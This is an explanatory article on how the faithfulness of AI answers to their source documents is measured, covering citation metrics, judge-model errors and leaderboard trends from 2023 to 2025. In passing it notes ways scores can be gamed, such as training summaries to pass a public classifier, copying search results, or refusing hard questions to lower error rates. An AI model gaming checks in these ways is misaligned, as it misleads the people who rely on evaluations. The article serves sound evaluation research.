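# Are AI answers becoming more faithful to their sources? Trends and forecasts

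## What does it mean for an AI answer to be faithful to its sources?

AI language models like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often have to base their answers on a source text, such as a contract that a lawyer wants summarized or web pages that the model looked up to answer a student's question. An answer is faithful to the degree that the source supports its claims, so a faithful answer can still be wrong if the source is wrong.

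A small example helps to keep the two apart. Suppose a leaflet for tourists contains these five sentences:

1. The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1889, for that year's World's Fair.
2. Gustave Eiffel's company built it of wrought iron, under a permit that ran for 20 years.
3. It was the tallest structure in the world until 1950.
4. It outlived its permit because it proved useful as a radio mast.
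5. "People come for the view and end up photographing the ironwork," says the guide Claire Morel.

Claire Morel does not exist, and sentence 3 is deliberately wrong, because the Chrysler Building in New York overtook the tower in 1930. A user gives a model this leaflet and asks for some basic facts about the tower and its builder, telling it to use only the leaflet and to cite a sentence for each fact. The answer contains five claims. A claim is the smallest statement that a reader can check on its own.

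| Claim in the answer | Sentence cited | Compared with the leaflet | Compared with the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower opened in 1889. | 1 | Supported | True |
| It was the world's tallest structure until 1950. | 3 | Supported | False |
| Its permit ran for 30 years. | 2 | Contradicted | False |
| It is about 330 metres high. | None | True but absent | True |
| Gustave Eiffel's birthplace was Paris. | 2 | Absent | False (it was Dijon) |

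The leaflet supports two of the five claims, so the answer scores 40 percent on faithfulness. It also scores 40 percent on factual accuracy, which means agreement with the world, because two of the claims are true, but they are not the same two. The opening date is both faithful and true. The 1950 claim is faithful but false, because the model correctly reported a mistake in the leaflet. The height is true but unfaithful, because the leaflet doesn't mention it. The permit and the birthplace are neither faithful nor true. A more accurate leaflet would have prevented the error about 1950 but not the one about the permit.

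A source can support a claim that it implies but doesn't state. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simple test: a claim is supported if an ordinary hearer would agree with the sentence "According to the source, [claim]." In one example, a paragraph says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. It supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, although it never gives his age. A harder case is the claim that *The Lord of the Rings* runs for 558 minutes, reached by adding the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes). The sum is right, but the reader must already know that those three films make up the trilogy. People will disagree about some claims of this kind, so every measurement of faithfulness will reflect a little of that disagreement.

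Researchers also disagree about claims that are true but missing from the source, like the tower's height. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check machine summaries of BBC articles. They called an error intrinsic if the summary misrepresented something in the article, and extrinsic if it added something the article did not contain. They found no consensus on whether to allow true additions, but argued for allowing them because good summaries draw on background knowledge. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, applied a stricter rule in their benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Models must use only the document, even where it conflicts with what they learned in training. This rule is practical because the checker needs only the document. It also protects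 readers, who cannot tell from the answer alone that the height is correct and the birthplace is wrong.

If the model had corrected the leaflet and written 1930, its claim would have been true but, under the strict rule, unfaithful. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts "Paris" as unfaithful when a document puts the 2024 Summer Olympics somewhere else and the user has asked for the document's version. Some tests deliberately reward following a false text. One is FaithEval, a set of 4,992 question-context pairs in the test suite *aiXamine* (2025). In FaithEval, the model should follow a context that defies common sense, reply "unknown" if the context lacks the answer, and report the conflict if the context contradicts itself.

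Whether people want an answer to stick to its source depends on the task. A summary of a witness statement should report what the statement says, but a tourist reading a leaflet with the wrong year in it would rather have the right one. The most useful answer for the tourist would probably give the leaflet's date and add that it looks wrong, though that answer may lose marks on a test that forbids outside knowledge.

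All these errors are popularly called "hallucinations", which blurs the differences between them. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how the word's meaning shifted from text with no basis in the source to fluent falsehood of any kind, and argue that anyone who uses it must first state what counts as the truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. By that definition, three of the five claims in the answer about the tower are hallucinations, namely the year 1950, the permit and the birthplace. Maynez and colleagues count whatever the document fails to support, which gives the height, the permit and the birthplace. Both definitions yield a hallucination rate of 60 percent, but a scorer who counts answers with at least one error would report 100 percent. Readers can't interpret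 a hallucination rate unless its publisher states what the count includes and what total it is divided by.

Some papers instead use "faithful" to mean that the model relied on the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that knows Germany's capital from training, writes "Berlin", and then cites a document that happens to agree. The document supports the claim but played no part in producing it. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) similarly separates context faithfulness, meaning that the source supports the answer, from process faithfulness, meaning that the model's written reasoning reflects how it reached the answer. Most published measurements concern support, which a reader can check by comparing the answer with the source, whereas checking reliance requires experiments on the model.

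Pham and colleagues also had people label each step of models' reasoning over supplied texts. Of the chains of reasoning with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5 percent still reached the right answer. The researchers chose hard cases, on which automatic checkers had disagreed, so the share in ordinary use may be quite different. Even so, a right answer is weak evidence that the model got it from the source.

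### Citations and quotations

Four of the five claims about the tower have a citation. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that lead to a real source and support the claim beside them. Citation coverage is the share of claims that have a supporting citation, counting only claims that need a source.

Citation accuracy = supporting citations ÷ all citations = 2 ÷ 4 = 50 percent

Citation coverage = claims with a supporting citation ÷ claims needing a source = 2 ÷ 5 = 40 percent

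The sentence cited for the permit contradicts the claim. The sentence cited for the birthplace mentions Eiffel but not where he was born. If the answer had cited a sixth sentence, that would have been a fabricated reference, meaning a citation to something that does not exist.

Accuracy can change while coverage stays the same. If the model dropped its two bad citations, accuracy would rise to 100 percent and coverage would stay at 40 percent. If it cited all five sentences after every claim, coverage would still be 40 percent, but accuracy would fall to 8 percent because only 2 of the 25 citations would support their claim.

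*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, April 2023) defined both measures, calling them citation precision (accuracy) and citation recall (coverage). For the study, 34 people graded four AI search engines by hand. The paper requires a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. A month later, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated the grading with a benchmark called ALCE.

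ALCE works sentence by sentence. It joins all the passages that a sentence cites and passes them to a judge model, here a small language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. The sentence scores 1 for recall if it has at least one citation and the joined passages imply it, and 0 otherwise. The average over all sentences is the answer's citation recall. A citation scores 1 for precision if its sentence scored 1 for recall and the citation is not "irrelevant". Write φ(p, s) = 1 when passage p implies sentence s. A citation c, from the set C attached to the sentence, is irrelevant when

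φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.

A citation does not count if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations fully support the sentence without it. Because of the second condition, citations that support a sentence only in combination still count. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence claiming that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one page cited for each half. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but removing either would leave half of it unsupported, so both count.

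For the answer about the tower, these rules produce the same 50 and 40 percent, provided each claim is in its own sentence. If the model had put the opening date and the permit in one sentence, the contradicted claim would have made the whole sentence fail, including the supported claim.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4), or 44 percent. It can hide differences between systems. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct cited sources for its own answers with a recall of 61.4 and a precision of 58.1. A much smaller model with a citation add-on cited sources for the same answers with a recall of 54.8 and a precision of 65.9. Their F1 scores were 59.7 and 59.8, although the larger model covered more claims and the smaller one made fewer bad citations.

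An answer can have good citations and still not be useful. Gao and colleagues showed that a system could score almost perfectly on citations by copying the top search result and citing it, so their benchmark, ALCE, also measures fluency and correctness. Jacovi and colleagues disqualify replies such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which is faithful to the financial report but doesn't help someone who asked why revenue fell.

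Quotations must meet a stricter standard than paraphrases. Quote fidelity requires that the words inside the quotation marks appear unaltered in the source and are attributed to the right speaker. Suppose the user asks what the guide thinks, and the model replies that, in Claire Morel's words, "people come for the view and end up photographing the iron". This would be acceptable as a paraphrase, but it fails as a quotation because Morel's word was "ironwork". Attributing her exact words to Gustave Eiffel would also fail.

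### How a claim gets into an answer

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for every possible token from the text so far, including the user's request and any document that came with it, then picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the model's predictions on a vast body of writing. OpenAI points out that this writing isn't labelled true or false, so the model learns what plausible text looks like. Spelling errors disappear as models grow, because spelling follows patterns. A model can't work out a little-known person's birthday from patterns, but it can still produce a plausible date if it never learned the real one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes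 hallucinations* that testing is also to blame, because a test that counts only right answers rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. The parameters and the supplied document both influence every word. This matters for faithfulness because the model produces "1889" and "330 metres" by the same process, and a reader can't tell from the finished text which of them the leaflet supplied.

Retrieval adds text that the user did not provide to the model's input. For ALCE, Gao and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages of 100 words. A separate program, the retriever, ranks the passages by how well they match the question, and the top few are numbered and added to the input with an instruction to cite them. In other systems, the model writes a search query, the search engine's results are added to the text so far, and the model continues predicting, perhaps writing another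 query. In both cases the model predicts its answer from text that includes the passages, but the answer can still fail to reflect them, and the search can miss the right passage.

In closed-book answering, the model has no document or search tool and answers only from its parameters. Such an answer has no source to be faithful to, so the usual test is factual accuracy. But a model can also name books, papers or court cases from memory, and a reader can check whether they exist.

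Abstention means replying that one does not know, or that the answer is not in the source. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, treat it as half of faithfulness. They ask each question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a version edited to remove the key information. A model over-answers when it gives an answer despite the missing information, and over-abstains when it declines to answer even though the passage contains the answer. Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, one of 39 models in the study, over-answered 23 percent of the time and over-abstained 7 percent, and most of the others also over-answered more often than they over-abstained. Some over-answers are correct because the model learned the fact in training. For example, if sentence 1 were deleted from the leaflet and a model still answered "1889" when asked when the tower opened,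 the answer would be correct but unfaithful to the leaflet.

A model generation is a developer's set of releases under one version number, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 or its successor Qwen3.5, both of which Zhang and colleagues tested. One generation usually contains models of several sizes, and many of these can run with or without extra reasoning before they answer. A fair comparison of generations therefore uses models of the same size, with the same settings, questions and judge. A change to any part of the test itself, such as the questions or the judge, is an instrument change, and scores from before and after it are not comparable.

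### Four settings

The evidence on faithfulness comes from four settings. A model may answer from a supplied document, from memory alone, or from a web search, or it may write a long research report with references after running many searches by itself. These settings require different skills, and a model can improve in one without improving in another.

To answer from a supplied document, a model must read carefully and avoid adding outside information. Wider knowledge helps less here and may even hurt, because it gives the model more facts to add that are true but not in the document. Answering from memory depends on what the model learned in training and on whether it can recognise gaps in its knowledge. Answering with web search also requires writing queries, choosing among pages and combining what they contain. The search engine can raise or lower the score of an unchanged model, so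 *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gave every model the same one.

Their results show that a model can do better than another on one of these abilities and worse on a different one. Claude 4.5 Opus scored higher than GPT 5.1 on supplied documents (62 to 50 percent) and search (73 to 62 percent), but lower on memory (31 to 43 percent). Some gaps between models also reflect how often they decline to answer, because the main score treats an abstention like a wrong answer. Claude 4 Sonnet declined to answer 45 percent of the memory questions, while Gemini 3 Pro declined 1 percent.

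Research reports require a model both to search for sources and to write at length. If a model supports each claim with probability 0.98, independently of the rest, a five-claim answer will contain no unsupported claims 90 percent of the time (0.98 to the power of 5), but a 100-claim report only 13 percent of the time (0.98 to the power of 100). Real errors tend to cluster, so the true numbers will differ, but a model that rarely makes an unsupported claim in a short answer can still make at least one in most of its long reports.

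## How are unsupported claims counted, and when is a trend in the count real?

To produce an error rate, a scorer splits each answer into claims, finds the part of the source relevant to each claim, decides whether it supports the claim, and adds up the results. Different choices at any of these steps give different rates for the same answers, so a published rate can rise or fall even when the models stay the same.

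The ALCE rules score whole sentences, so a supported claim can fail because of an unsupported one in the same sentence. To avoid this, scorers often have a language model split each sentence into single claims first. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, does this. Its judge model checks claims against general knowledge as well as the supplied text, so the tower's height, which isn't in the leaflet, could pass there but fail under a rule that allows only the supplied text.

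A judge can easily find the right passage in a short source by reading all of it. This is harder when the judge compares a claim with one piece of a document at a time. A method that matches claims to single sentences can miss support that is spread over two. For example, checking a claim about George Harrison's age when his album came out may require his birth date from one sentence and the release date from another. The method may then count the claim as unsupported although the source implies it.

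The last step is to add up the results, either by claim or by answer. Google's FACTS test, which checks answers based on supplied documents, counts by answer, so one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. The two rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose an old model writes 10 claims per answer, 2 percent of them unsupported, and a new model writes 30, 1 percent of them unsupported. The rate per claim has halved, but if the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim has risen from 18 to 26 percent.

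### Who decides whether a claim is supported?

Researchers test automatic methods against human labels, although people also disagree with each other. *FaithBench* (2024) has such labels for summaries of 75 short articles, each summarized by ten models. Annotators marked a passage as "unwanted" if the article contradicted it or failed to support it, "benign" if it was missing from the article but supported by general knowledge, and "questionable" if they couldn't tell. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) gave each summary the worst label that a majority of its annotators agreed on. By their counts, 396 of the 750 summaries, or 53 percent, contained something unwanted. Adding the questionable summaries raises the rate to 62 percent, and adding the benign ones as well raises it to 73 percent.

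Those rates are far higher than the models would show on ordinary articles, because FaithBench uses articles on which automatic detectors had disagreed most. This selection also makes the set hard for the detectors.

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so most published rates come from software. Some evaluations use a small trained classifier, like ALCE's judge. The AI company Vectara has run a public leaderboard since 2023 with its own classifier, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), whose open version has 110 million parameters. Other evaluations instruct a general model like GPT-4o to check whether claims are supported.

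Balanced accuracy is the usual measure of how well a judge agrees with people. It is the average of sensitivity, the share of unfaithful answers the judge flags, and specificity, the share of faithful answers it passes. Guessing gives 50 percent. Plain accuracy is misleading when most answers are faithful, because a judge that passes nearly everything scores well. Cheng and colleagues compared 13 combinations of judge and instructions with human ratings of 320 answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest plain accuracy, at 81 percent, but its published precision and recall imply that it caught only 10 of the 68 answers people had rated unfaithful.

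On FaithBench, Tamber and colleagues measured these balanced accuracies, leaving out the benign and questionable summaries:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary at once | 52.6% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o with the FACTS instructions | 65.9% |
| o3-mini-high with the FACTS instructions | 68.8% |
| FaithJudge, using GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| FaithJudge, using o3-mini-high | 84.0% |

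HHEM's result is a little unfair to it, because its disagreements with other detectors helped decide which articles went into the set. Averaged over four sets of human labels, HHEM reached 65.8 percent on whole summaries, compared with 77.4 percent for GPT-4o with its best instructions.

Tamber and colleagues proposed FaithJudge, a method in which the judge model reads the other nine summaries of the same article, along with the errors that people marked in them, before judging a summary. With this method, o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 15 points higher than with the FACTS instructions. FaithJudge's ranking of ten models was also closer to the human one, with 6 of the 45 pairs in a different order, compared with 16 for HHEM's leaderboard. However, FaithJudge only works on articles that people have already annotated. It also has trouble with borderline summaries, and its balanced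 accuracy with o3-mini-high drops to 77.6 percent when benign and questionable summaries count as unfaithful.

The FACTS test averages the scores of a panel of judges from different developers, and the judges mark evasive answers as wrong. HHEM's leaderboard doesn't check for evasive answers, though it does track replies of five words or fewer as refusals. A model that copied out the article would score very well on that leaderboard.

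The current FACTS judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are newer than those in the table but still make many mistakes. On the 320 human-rated answers, GPT-5 flagged 46 of the 68 unfaithful ones and passed 183 of the 252 faithful ones, a balanced accuracy of 70 percent. These counts again follow from the published precision and recall.

### What judge errors do to a trend

The effect of judge errors on a rate is simple to calculate. The judge flags some of the unsupported claims, correctly, and some of the supported ones, by mistake:

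observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a good judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.96, and an old model makes 100 unsupported claims in every 1,000. The judge correctly flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 4 percent of the 900 supported claims, or 36. The observed rate is 12.6 percent, not far from the true 10 percent.

A new model has 10 unsupported claims in 1,000. The judge correctly flags 9 of them and wrongly flags 4 percent of the other 990, or about 40, so the published rate is 4.9 percent. The true rate has fallen tenfold, but the published rate has fallen by a factor of only 2.6, and four out of five flags are now false alarms. If the next model's true rate falls tenfold again, to 0.1 percent, the published rate will fall only from 4.9 to 4.1 percent. Progress would appear to level off just above 4 percent because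 the judge wrongly flags 4 percent of supported claims.

The formula also shows how much a judge distorts comparisons between models. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. Here that factor is 0.86, so a real gap of 9 points is measured as 7.7. On FaithBench, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones, which gives a factor of 0.68. For GPT-5 judging the FACTS answers, the factor is about 0.40.

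Solving the formula for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the new model, this gives (0.0486 − 0.04) ÷ 0.86 = 0.01, the correct 1 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for judge models and warn that some reported improvements may come from judge errors rather than better models.

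The correction needs good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a calibration set, a sample labelled by both people and the judge. When error rates are low, a small change in specificity can greatly change the result. If specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.96, the same observed 4.9 percent would give an impossible estimated true rate, slightly below zero. Even with 1,000 supported claims in the calibration set, the 95 percent margin on a specificity of 0.96 is about 1.2 points either way. After the division, that margin grows to 1.4 points, which is larger than the 1 percent rate being measured. Narrowing the margin on the true rate to 0.2 points would take about 50,000 human labels.

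At that point it may be better to have people check the model's answers directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when it is better to use human labels to calibrate a judge than to label the test answers themselves, assuming that automatic judging is free and unlimited. By their formula, if a judge is right 93 percent of the time on both kinds of answer, calibrating it is the better use of the labels only when the true rate is between about 10 and 90 percent. The best current models may well be below that range on easy documents, so we could learn more about them from a modest human check than from a huge automatic one.

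All this assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on every model, which often isn't true. FaithJudge flagged fewer summaries than people did for Command-R, Mistral and Qwen in particular. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. The questions tested factual accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies to faithfulness.

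Newer models may make subtler errors that the judge misses more often, which would distort the trend. Suppose the true rate of unsupported claims stays at 10 percent, but the judge now catches only 60 percent of them instead of 90. The observed rate falls from 12.6 to 9.6 percent, so the new model appears to have improved by about a quarter. A fair comparison therefore needs fresh human labels for each generation of models.

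### Other sources of false trends

Whether a newer model scores better than an older one can depend on how refusals are counted. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0 percent of the FACTS memory questions correctly, and the newer GPT-5 answered 55.7 percent. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3 percent of the questions and o3 only 1.9 percent. Of the questions they attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3 percent right and o3 58.2 percent. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a series that switches between them can't show a trend. The same problem arises when models answer from documents, since a model can lower its error rate by refusing the hard questions. FaithJudge's leaderboard prevents this by counting an invalid reply as a hallucination, but its rate then combines two different failures.

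If test questions get into the training data, scores rise without any gain in ability. Cheng and colleagues keep about half of the FACTS questions private for this reason. A model that scores much better on the public half may have trained on those questions. Leaked articles probably matter less in summarization tests, because a summary has no single right answer to memorize. HHEM creates a different risk because the classifier is public. A developer could train a model to write summaries that HHEM classifies as faithful, even when they aren't.

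Some tests are built from questions that models have already failed. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a test of expert knowledge whose makers rejected any question that leading models could answer. When the test came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and o1 scored 8 percent, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). This screening guaranteed low first scores and some of the later rise. A model that gets a question right half the time will sometimes fail it during screening by chance, and would do better on a second try without having improved. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem in their memory test by screening questions with five open-weight models that were not among those they ranked.

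Screening also tends to keep questions with faulty answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would appear to have an error rate of about 16 percent.

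Earlier research found that models tend to favour their own output, which is why the FACTS panel uses judges from different developers. Tamber and colleagues tested for this bias by having three models judge one another on the same 511 tasks. The table gives the number of answers each judge flagged.

| Model that wrote the answers | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: o3-mini-high | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
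|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31 | 52 | 71 |
| o3-mini-high | 29 | 64 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72 | 105 | 110 |

The judges show no visible favouritism toward their own answers. Gemini and o3-mini-high each ranked the other first, and Llama ranked itself last. Three models are too few to rule out favouritism, but the difference in strictness between judges is much larger than any such bias. The same Gemini answers have an error rate of 6 percent with one judge and 14 percent with another.

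### One try or several

Most tests ask each question once, which leaves some noise. If a model summarizes 500 documents and 25 of the summaries are unfaithful, its rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.9 points. A drop to 4 percent in the next version could easily be due to chance.

A single try also can't distinguish a model that always fails on the same few questions from one that fails now and then on many. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured this difference with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The top five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent (range 80.5 to 92.4) when they had to be consistently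 right across repeated runs and variants.

This test doesn't measure faithfulness, and 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, but its scoring method is useful here. The best models score within 2 points of each other on a single try, while the stricter count spreads them over 12 points and leaves room to see further progress. The two counts don't belong on the same chart, because switching from one to the other would look like a collapse in performance. This test is also built from old failures, since it includes an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong.

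Repeated runs can also show whether asking again will help. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test about land changes seen from satellites, asked each model the same 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, right once or twice on 13, and wrong every time on 20. Most of its failures therefore recurred on every run, and asking again would not have exposed them. The weaker GPT-6 Luna was right on some runs and wrong on others for 100 questions. Its average for a single run works out to 40 percent, but it was right all three times on only 19 percent of questions.

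An equivalent test for faithfulness would have a model summarize each document several times. Researchers would then report both the average error rate and the share of documents with no error in any summary.

### Joining two series

Tests have to change, because judges go out of date and questions become too easy. Version 2 of FACTS, for example, kept the documents and questions from version 1 but replaced the three judges with two newer ones and changed their instructions. Both sets of judges were compared with human raters on the same 320 answers. The published precision and recall imply that the old judges passed 86 percent of these answers on average and the new ones 70 percent, while people passed 79 percent. A chart that combined the two versions would show a fall of about 16 points even if the answers had not changed.

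To join two series, testers need to run the same models on both versions. If only the judge has changed, rescoring saved answers is better still, because new answers would add noise of their own. The judge-error formula suggests how to convert the scores. Each judge's observed rate is a straight-line function of the true rate, so two judges' observed rates are also related by a straight line:

new rate = a + b × old rate

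Here b is the new judge's shrinkage factor divided by the old judge's, and a depends mainly on the two judges' false alarms. Two models are enough to draw the line, but checking whether it fits requires at least three.

Converting old counts to a new judge's scale can leave a lot of uncertainty, as the counts that Tamber and colleagues published for three models show. If a series had switched its judge from Gemini 2.0 Flash to o3-mini-high, the counts for these models would have risen from 31 to 52, from 29 to 64 and from 72 to 105. Older counts could then be converted using the best-fitting line, roughly new = 25 + 1.1 × old, or more simply by multiplying them by the average ratio, about 1.75. For an older model with 50 flagged answers, the two methods give similar estimates, 80 and 88. For a model with only 10, the line gives 36 and the ratio gives 18.

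That twofold gap is at the low end, where the best models are, and no model in the overlap had a count that low. Adding more models to the overlap, especially very good ones, would help but wouldn't solve every problem. If the new judge is stricter with one developer's style of writing than another's, no single line will convert both developers' counts correctly. If the documents have changed as well as the judge, the line also has to account for the difference in difficulty, which may vary by model. Some old models can no longer be run. A joined series should therefore have a wider margin of error before the join than after it, and a change of direction exactly at the join is very weak evidence of a real change.

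### A checklist for reading a trend

- Find out what the rate counts (claims, answers or citations) and what it is divided by.
- Check that the questions, judge, instructions and number of tries stayed the same throughout. If not, look for models that were run on both versions.
- Look for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, measured on recent models. If the rate is close to the judge's false-alarm rate, a flat line is not evidence that progress has stopped.
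- Compare answer lengths and refusal rates between the old and new models.
- Ask how the questions were chosen, and whether the models could have seen them in training.
- Compare the change with the margin of error. On 500 documents, a difference of one point between two low rates is usually noise.
- Give more weight to a trend that also appears with a judge from another developer, or in a sample checked by people.

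## Do newer models stay closer to a document they are given?

On short news articles, Claude and Gemini models became much more faithful between 2023 and early 2025. GPT models already did so well in 2023 that the same test had little room to show improvement. Since early 2025, newer models have improved or worsened depending on the developer and the test. Some did worse on longer documents than the models they replaced.

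Two public series cover these years: Vectara's leaderboard for summaries and Google's FACTS Grounding test for longer answers about a document. Both changed in late 2025, so each is effectively two shorter series.

### Short news articles, 2023 to 2025

For its *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Vectara asked each model to summarize 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, using only the information in each document. Content filters made some models refuse some documents, so Vectara counted only the 831 that every model summarized. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its 831 summaries that HHEM, Vectara's classifier, flags as unfaithful.

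In November 2023, Vectara ranked twelve models by how often their summaries of a document included information the document didn't support. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.0 percent, and Google's PaLM-Chat had the highest, 27.2 percent. By August 2025 the list had well over a hundred models, and the lowest rates were 0.6 percent for Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B and 0.7 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

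Vectara replaced the judge between the two lists, so the apparent fivefold improvement may partly reflect the new judge. Six of the original twelve models have the same average summary length in both lists, to a tenth of a word, so Vectara almost certainly rescored their saved summaries. GPT-4's rate fell from 3.0 to 1.8 percent, while Claude 2's rose from 8.5 to 17.4 and Llama 2 7B's from 5.6 to 11.3. A chart that joined the two lists would show Claude 2's rate doubling, even though its summaries almost certainly hadn't changed.

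The August 2025 list avoids this problem because it scores old and new models with one judge, HHEM-2.1. These are its rates for the main models of three developers, arranged by release date:

| Developer | 2023 | First half of 2024 | Second half of 2024 | February 2025 | June to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4: 1.8% | GPT-4o: 1.5% | – | GPT-4.5: 1.2% | GPT-5, high reasoning effort: 1.4% |
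| Anthropic | Claude 2: 17.4% | Claude 3 Opus: 10.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 4.6% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 4.4% | Claude Opus 4.1: 4.2% |
| Google | PaLM 2: 14.1% | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 9.1% | Gemini 1.5 Pro (update): 6.6% | Gemini 2.0 Pro: 0.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 2.6% |

With 831 documents, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between two models is about 1.3 points when both models' rates are near 2 percent, and about 2 points when both are near 4.5 percent.

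The GPT row therefore shows little change. GPT-4's 1.8 percent is about 15 summaries, and GPT-5's 1.4 percent is about 12. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo had only 1.9 percent. But GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and the reasoning model o3, both released in 2025, did clearly worse, at 4.9 and 6.8 percent. o3's predecessor, o1, had 2.4 percent.

Claude's rate fell by almost three quarters between mid-2023 and October 2024, far more than sampling error could explain. It then stopped falling, and five later entries, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.1, are all between 4.2 and 4.8 percent.

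Google's biggest gain came between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Pro. The share of summaries flagged later rose to 2.6 percent, from about 7 summaries to about 22, an increase that is also larger than the 1.2-point margin. A March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had only 1.1 percent of its summaries flagged, but it did not summarize about 5 percent of the documents.

By 2025 this test could no longer separate the best models. First place and GPT-5 differed by about seven summaries, and with this many models on the list, some of those at the top will have ranked there partly by chance. Intel's Neural-Chat-7B, an early small model, had the same rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A short news story is easy to summarize faithfully if the model stays close to the original sentences, so a low rate on this test is weak evidence of how a model would handle a contract or a technical manual.

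### Vectara's harder test

Vectara also cited the clustering of models at the top as its reason for replacing the test set in late 2025. The new set has more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, and they run to as many as 32,000 tokens. They cover ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and technology, and Vectara classes about half of them as high complexity. An easy article is a personal essay about panic attacks, while a hard one is a page from a chip's reference manual that explains which input pins set the order in which the device tries its boot modes.

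The instructions also changed, and models must now use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary under 20 percent of the article's length. The judge is also newer, HHEM-2.3 instead of HHEM-2.1, according to the software company DEV.co. Vectara has kept the articles private and excludes refusals from the hallucination rate. Its chart of the best 25 models leaves out any that summarized fewer than 95 percent of the articles.

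Rates rose, but very unevenly. Several models appear on both tests:

| Model | Old test, August 2025 | New test, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high effort), 4.9% (minimal) | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | Over 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate on the new test. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newly released strongest model, had a rate of 13.6 percent and missed the top 25. gpt-oss-120b's rate rose, and the gap between it and Flash-Lite grew from half a point on the old test to at least 6.7 points on the new one. This suggests that the new articles were not simply harder for every model.

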